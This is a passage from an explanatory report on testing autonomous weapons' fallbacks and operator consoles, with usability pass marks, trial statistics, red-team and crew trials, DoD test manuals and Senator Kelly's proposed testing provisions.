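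A better starting point is the international standards body ISO's definition of usability, which Puscas also cites. It asks how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified context. For the missile launcher, the users could be crews who have completed the normal course and had no part in the design. The context could be the third hour of a night watch, with eight tracks on the screen and one data link down. The goals come from the three levels of situation awareness:

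- **Perceive the weapon's state.** Within 2 seconds of looking at the console, at least 95 per cent of operators correctly report whether the launcher will fire without further action from them.
- **Understand a classification.** Within 6 seconds of opening a track, at least 90 per cent correctly name the main evidence for its label and one available source that the classifier has not used.
- **Predict the next action.** Within 4 seconds of a simulated fault, at least 95 per cent correctly state what the launcher will do next and when.

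Each requirement has a task, a time limit and a pass mark, so testers can determine whether a console meets it. The 6-second limit comes from the 12-second check in the time budget. If operators needed 15 seconds to understand a classification, the team would have to improve the console or stop relying on operator consent for that kind of attack.

The pass marks have to agree with the hazard calculation. In the earlier example of a ship's gun, the team assumed that the operator would fail to intervene 1 time in 10. Suppose that an operator of this launcher has to succeed at all three tasks to intervene correctly, and that errors in them are independent. The chance of success is then:

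0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81

The operator would fail about 1 time in 5, before allowing for a wrong decision or a slip at the controls, so a console that only just passed would not support the assumed rate. Each task would need a success rate of nearly 97 per cent for the combined rate to reach 90 per cent. Otherwise the team should give the operator less credit and strengthen another safeguard.

MIL-STD-1472 sets another pass mark, which is that a standard time-sensitive task must take no longer than on the existing or predecessor system. This is not enough by itself. If a check must take no more than 12 seconds but took 20 on the old console, a new console that took 19 would comply and still be too slow.

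Designers also need to watch operators at work before choosing the tasks. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about where it pointed, not about the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Designers responded with interfaces that removed direct control of those movements. A test of how quickly operators could level the wings would have measured something they did not need to do. Similarly, it would be a mistake to test whether a weapon's operators can recite the names of its modes when they need to know whether it is about to fire.

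The measurements can also go out of date. A software update may change how the weapon classifies targets but leave the screen looking the same, so operators may still expect the weapon to behave as it did before. The contract should require the team to repeat the tests on understanding and prediction after any such update, with both new crews and crews who learned the previous version, because the experienced crews may do worse.

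## Testing the fallback and the interface together

A fallback and a console can each pass their own tests and still fail when used together. The hazard calculation for the ship's gun assumed that the monitor misses 1 fault in 50 and that the operator then fails to intervene 1 time in 10, so together they let through 1 fault in 500. Checking that combined figure requires testing the monitor and the operator together.

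### Four stages of testing

A test programme can move from simulation to faults injected on a bench, then to hardware trials with the link cut, and finally to trials with crews who don't know that a fault is coming. Each stage costs more than the last, so testers use the early stages to fix obvious defects and choose cases for the later ones.

| Stage | What the testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
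| Simulation | Run the software through thousands of combinations of weather, position and fault | Missed triggers; fallbacks that start too late to work |
| Injected faults | Create faults in the real computers, then run them for long periods without faults | Missed triggers; nuisance activations; delay from fault to fallback |
| Hardware trials | Cut or jam the link to a real weapon with an inert warhead | Time to declare a lost link; route; state of the weapon; behaviour when the link returns |
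| Crew trials | Give trained crews rare, unannounced faults during long normal watches | Time to notice; correct interventions; wrongful stops |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test plans to include simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". A drone losing its link near a hostile border is one such condition. A team could simulate 100,000 lost links with different winds, fuel loads and headings, and identify every case in which the drone crossed the border.

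On the bench, testers can freeze the tracker, delay its messages, give it a false position or briefly lower the voltage supplied to both the monitor and the console. They also need to combine faults. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, but 12 well-chosen runs are enough to include every combination of any three conditions. The manual lists this method, combinatorial testing, along with fuzz testing, which feeds software random and unexpected inputs. Testers also need long runs without faults to check for false alarms, because a monitor that triggered constantly would never miss a fault.

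For the hardware trials, testers should cut the link in several ways, because unplugging an antenna produces a clean break, whereas a real jammer may produce bursts of interference or block only one direction. They should also restore the link while an old attack command is waiting, to check that the drone discards it. The test range needs a way to stop the weapon that is separate from the system on trial. The plan also has to cover launch, towing and recovery, since the drone boat that capsized its support boat in 2025 was being towed.

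#### Keeping the crew surprised

Crews who know they are in a fault trial will look for faults. Patriot batteries in 2003 averaged one engagement in 2,600 hours of watch. No trial can reproduce a rate that low, but testers can at least make faults uncommon. In a hypothetical trial, each crew stands ten four-hour watches in a simulator with ordinary traffic. A fault occurs in one watch, chosen at random, and the instructors in the room don't know which.

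In some trials the monitor works, and the crew have to notice that the weapon has switched to hold fire. In others the testers have secretly disabled the monitor, so only the crew can stop a wrongful engagement. Some watches also include a genuine attack, in which the crew should let the weapon fire, so that a crew can't get full marks by stopping every engagement.

A crew that has seen one fault will expect another, so testers should report first encounters separately. They also have to count crews that never notice the fault. If 40 of 46 crews notice it after an average of three seconds and the other six never do, reporting only the average leaves out the six crews that matter most.

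A Department of Defense manual requires evaluators to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. These are good questions for a crew trial, but the manual sets no pass marks, so each programme has to write its own.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p each time it is needed, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

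(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a fallback works in all of 300 trials, the testers can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule also applies to nuisance activations, so 3,000 hours without one support a claim of fewer than one per 1,000 hours.

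Failures during the trial raise the number required:

| Failures seen | Trials to show 1 in 10 | Trials to show 1 in 50 | Trials to show 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 149 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 236 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 61 | 313 | About 6,300 |

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good designs. A fallback that fails 1 time in 3,000 has a third of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the team plans 6,300 trials and allows two failures, the chance of passing rises to about 65 per cent. The team has to choose the plan in advance, because the 95 per cent figure no longer holds if the team extends the trial only after seeing a failure. If the team repairs the fault, it has to start the trials again, because the earlier ones tested a different version.

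Some trials are too small to support strong claims. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, 17 of 20 operators noticed that a gun had gone into hold fire. Even if all 20 had noticed, the trial would have supported only a claim that at least 86 per cent of operators notice. To support a claim of 95 per cent, 59 operators would have to be tested and all of them would have to notice. If 4 crews in 40 fail to intervene, the observed failure rate is 1 in 10 but the upper bound is 21 per cent, so a cautious hazard calculation would use about 1 in 5.

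#### Trials that are not independent

A team might reach 3,000 trials by making 30 flights and cutting the link 100 times in each. But cuts in one flight share the same aircraft, weather and software settings. If every cut in a flight had the same result, the team would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10 per cent.

Cuts in the same flight are usually partly correlated. To find the equivalent number of independent trials, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between them. With 100 cuts in a flight and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 3,000 cuts are then equivalent to about 275 independent ones, which support a claim of 1.1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. More flights with fewer cuts in each would give better evidence.

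Random trials estimate how often a weapon fails under a given mix of conditions, but an enemy can seek out the conditions in which it fails. Suppose a drone's fallback fails only if jamming starts during the two seconds while the drone is switching ground stations. Randomly timed trials might put the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can wait for the switch and cause the failure nearly every time. The programme therefore also needs a red team, a group that deliberately searches for conditions that defeat the weapon.

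#### A cheaper way to test the pair

Showing directly that the monitor and the operator together miss no more than 1 fault in 500 would take about 1,500 trials with a crew at the console. That is far too many at 40 hours a crew.

The team can split the claim in two instead. It first injects 149 faults and checks that the monitor detects all of them, which supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 50. It then disables the monitor without telling the crews and checks that 29 crews all intervene, which supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 10. Because the second trial measures how crews perform without the alarm, the team can multiply the two rates to get 1 in 500. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has at least 90 per cent confidence.

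Switching off the monitor and introducing a crude fault could make the test too easy, because the faults that a monitor misses in service may be subtle ones that crews miss too. Testers should use faults that the monitor missed in simulation or bench tests, if they have any.

### What simulation adds and what it cannot replace

Simulation is very good at finding failures, especially in timing, because a computer can run 3,000 simulated link losses overnight, repeat a case with one detail changed, and destroy a simulated ship without hurting anyone. It is weaker evidence that no failures remain, because a simulator includes only what somebody thought to put in it. If its designers modelled jamming as a single, complete loss of the link, the fallback could pass every run and still fail against jamming that comes in bursts.

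The same engineers may also have made the same mistake in both the monitor and the simulator. For example, a team that wrongly believes a boat can slow by 2 metres per second every second might use that figure in both. The simulation would then show the boat stopping in time when the real boat would not.

Testers can limit this risk by using the simulator to predict each hardware trial before running it. Suppose 60 real link losses all match the predictions. By the rule of three, up to 5 per cent of other cases could still differ, and all of those could be failures. The 3,000 simulated runs therefore cannot establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by themselves. They can support it if the team also has a reason to trust the simulator in untested cases, such as a proof of the monitor and measured limits on braking and position errors.

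CNAS (2025) warns that measures of a module's performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. A classifier might improve from 95 to 97 per cent accuracy by getting better at identifying easy cases, such as distant merchant ships, which would not help a crew facing an ambiguous boat nearby. Crew trials have a different limit. No simulator can make a crew believe they are about to die, so the trials probably overstate how well crews would perform in combat.

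### Why test results expire

A test result applies to one version of the weapon, used in certain conditions by crews with certain training. Mechanical parts change slowly, but a supplier can replace a classifier overnight. The Department of Defense points out that training can produce different models from the same data, so a retrained classifier is a new component even if the supplier changed nothing deliberately. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can also alter its behaviour, so testers need the version that will run on the weapon.

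The manual separates the data used for development from an independent test set, which the developers never see. The test set should include familiar cases and new ones, such as fishing boats with cranes if the training photographs had none. Testers also have to keep adding to it, since developers learn something about the set each time they hear how their model did.

A pass is weaker evidence when a supplier has made repeated attempts. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit and a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Reviewers should therefore see the results for every version, including those that failed.

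Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. A team can decide beforehand which changes cancel which results:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Supplier retrains the classifier | Independent images; unfamiliar-object alarms; crews' predictions of what the weapon will do |
| Engineers change the monitor or the fallback | Injected faults and link cuts, counted from zero |
| Designers change the console | Crew trials, with both new and experienced crews |
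| Enemy introduces a new jammer or decoy | Red-team trials; hardware trials; simulator predictions |
| Unit moves to a different climate or sea area | Independent images; nuisance activations; link gaps |

A change to the main controller does not cancel the proof of a separate run-time monitor, which reduces the testing that each update needs.

The manual requires testers to make it possible to promptly detect data drift, in which the inputs in service gradually stop resembling those in the tests. It also calls for them to support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version can still cope with the enemy's current methods.

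### The Pentagon's guidance and its testers

The Pentagon divides this work between developmental testers, who check whether a design meets its specification while engineers can still change it, and operational testers, who check whether ordinary crews can carry out a mission with it in realistic conditions. The manual covers operational testing. For developmental testing, the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February. In September it added a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025), which covers Directive 3000.09 among other policies.

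The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and leaves a significant gap by excluding reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods mature. It covers a classifier trained on labelled photographs but not software that learned to steer a group of drones by trial and error in a simulator, even though that software may behave less predictably. A programme that uses such software must still satisfy the directive, but has to devise more of the test method itself.

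The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the managers who buy weapons, approves any exceptions to the manual for the programmes the office oversees. In its budget request in 2026, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Congress had not settled the matter by 15 November, six weeks into the financial year, and the defence spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft. If the cut goes through and the number of reviews doubles, the office will have a sixth as much money for each review. It would probably have to rely more on data from manufacturers, who have the strongest interest in their systems passing.

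Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill would give a new command for autonomous systems some authority over testing. That would put testers close to the crews who use the weapons. But the command would be judging the readiness of drones it had orders to field quickly, so it should not replace an independent test office.

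### The Senate's provisions on testing and reporting

Senator Mark Kelly's bill also contains the most detailed proposals on testing. As introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026, it would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision until the operational test director certifies it. The certification review would have to include an independent red-team assessment under jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications. Testing would have to be repeated after any "significant software update or change in operational environment".

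The bill does not define "significant", so a supplier could describe a retrained classifier as routine maintenance. A contract would therefore need a list of triggers like the one in the table. Supervised weapons arguably need joint testing most, because they depend on the operator as a safeguard, but a manufacturer might also argue that a gun with a supervisor needs no certificate.

The bill would require the director to publish test standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. Publication would let outsiders judge whether the benchmarks are demanding enough. It could also help an enemy, although the bill requires the standards to be unclassified only as far as practicable.

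On training, Kelly's bill would require:

- certification in working with an autonomous system, beyond knowing how to operate it;
- practice without satellite navigation, under electronic attack and with degraded communications;
- retraining tied to software updates.

Operators would also be able to report an inadequate interface or doubts about a weapon's reliability "without fear of reprisal". This protection matters because the crew may be the first to notice that a console shows the wrong mode, and their commander may be under pressure to call the weapon ready.

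#### A record of near misses

The bill would also create a central repository of incidents. Units would have to report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour, failures in the interaction between people and machines, and cases where a weapon selected the wrong target, even if it never fired. Reports of that last kind are valuable because a wrongful engagement that an operator stops does no damage and would otherwise not be investigated.

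Kelly modelled the repository on aviation safety reporting, which depends on people admitting mistakes that nobody else saw. His bill protects operators who report concerns about reliability and interfaces, but the repository section does not expressly protect someone who reports their own error. The Pentagon would have to add that protection through the requirement to follow aviation practice.

The repository would need to record use as well as failures, because ten missed triggers are alarming in 100 link losses but much less so in 100,000. The findings would go to the rest of the Pentagon and, in classified briefings, to Congress. The bill does not require anyone to warn allies who own the same weapon. South Africa said it never received that kind of warning about its anti-aircraft guns.

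#### What happened to the proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the bill includes an incident repository and testing criteria. The operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The bill also includes an assessment of how AI affects military personnel's skills.

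The bill then stalled. BillTrack50's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records the withdrawal of a motion to take it up on 23 July. House members had meanwhile taken a different approach. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes their plan for guidelines on AI that recommends or influences the use of force. The guidelines would cover planning software as well as weapons.

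None of the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons was law when the House Armed Services Committee released the final defence bill on 8 December. The bill has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office and on an alternative test pathway, which the Senate committee had also covered. It also has a "test and evaluation repository", which is easy to confuse with Kelly's. The House committee described the bill's repository as a register of places where the Pentagon can test weapons, so it would not collect reports of failures.

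Without waiting for Congress, programmes can require red-team trials, retesting and incident reports in their contracts, and commanders can protect sailors who complain about a console.

### Speed against evidence

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new Pentagon headquarters for drones must reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, dated 30 November 2026, the headquarters' mission is to help "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The deadline applies to the headquarters, not to any one weapon, but it will make long trials unpopular.

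Those trials can be long. The invented crew trial takes 40 hours per crew, or 1,840 hours for 46 crews. One simulator running 12 hours a day would need 153 days, half the time between the memo and the deadline. If an enemy changes its jamming every two months, part of the result will be out of date before the trial ends. Delay also harms soldiers, who have to rely on an older defence or none while they wait, and a weapon that sometimes fails may still save more lives than it takes.

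But if a team skips the trials, the failures still happen. Suppose 1,000 drones each lose their link ten times a year. If the fallback fails 1 time in 100, about 100 drones a year will go astray. If it fails 1 time in 10,000, about one will. A team that has made 20 test flights without a failure can't tell which of these rates its fallback has. It will find out in combat, where an enemy may recover the wreckage before the engineers do. A serious accident can also cause a longer delay than a trial would have, as when the Navy halted its drone-boat activity in 2025 for a safety review.

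Much of the delay is avoidable. Four simulators would cut the crew trial to 38 days. CNAS argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash with nobody aboard puts fewer lives at risk. That argument is right for a drone over an empty range, but it applies less well to a boat that needs a crewed vessel to tow it.

Commanders can also bring a weapon into service in stages. After 300 independent link cuts without a failure, they might allow a drone to patrol over open sea, with an operator's consent for every attack. After 3,000, they could allow flights near a town. These limits let a useful weapon enter service early while restricting it to uses that the test evidence supports. They work only if the programme keeps testing after the first stage, when managers will be tempted to spend the money on more drones.

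### An acceptance checklist

A reviewer should ask for evidence on each of these points before accepting the fallback and the interface.

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The team chose its pass marks and number of trials in advance | A dated plan, with results for every version tested, including those that failed |
| The fallback triggers when it should | Injected-fault records for each hazard, with enough independent trials for the claimed rate |
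| Nuisance activations are rare | A log of fault-free running, at least three times as long as the claimed interval if there were no activations |
| The weapon reaches its safe state without a link | Recordings of hardware trials with a real jammer in each phase of the mission, including the link's return |
| Crews notice faults and act correctly | First-encounter results with the monitor working and secretly disabled, showing slow crews, crews that never noticed and wrongful stops |
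| The stop control works when the main software does not | Measurements at the firing circuit with the console frozen and its power cut |
| The simulator is a fair guide | Predictions dated before the hardware trials, set beside the results |
| An enemy cannot easily defeat the fallback | An independent red team's report, with a retest of each weakness the team repaired |
| The results apply to the weapon in service | Matching software and model versions, a list of changes that require retesting, and a named person who can suspend use |
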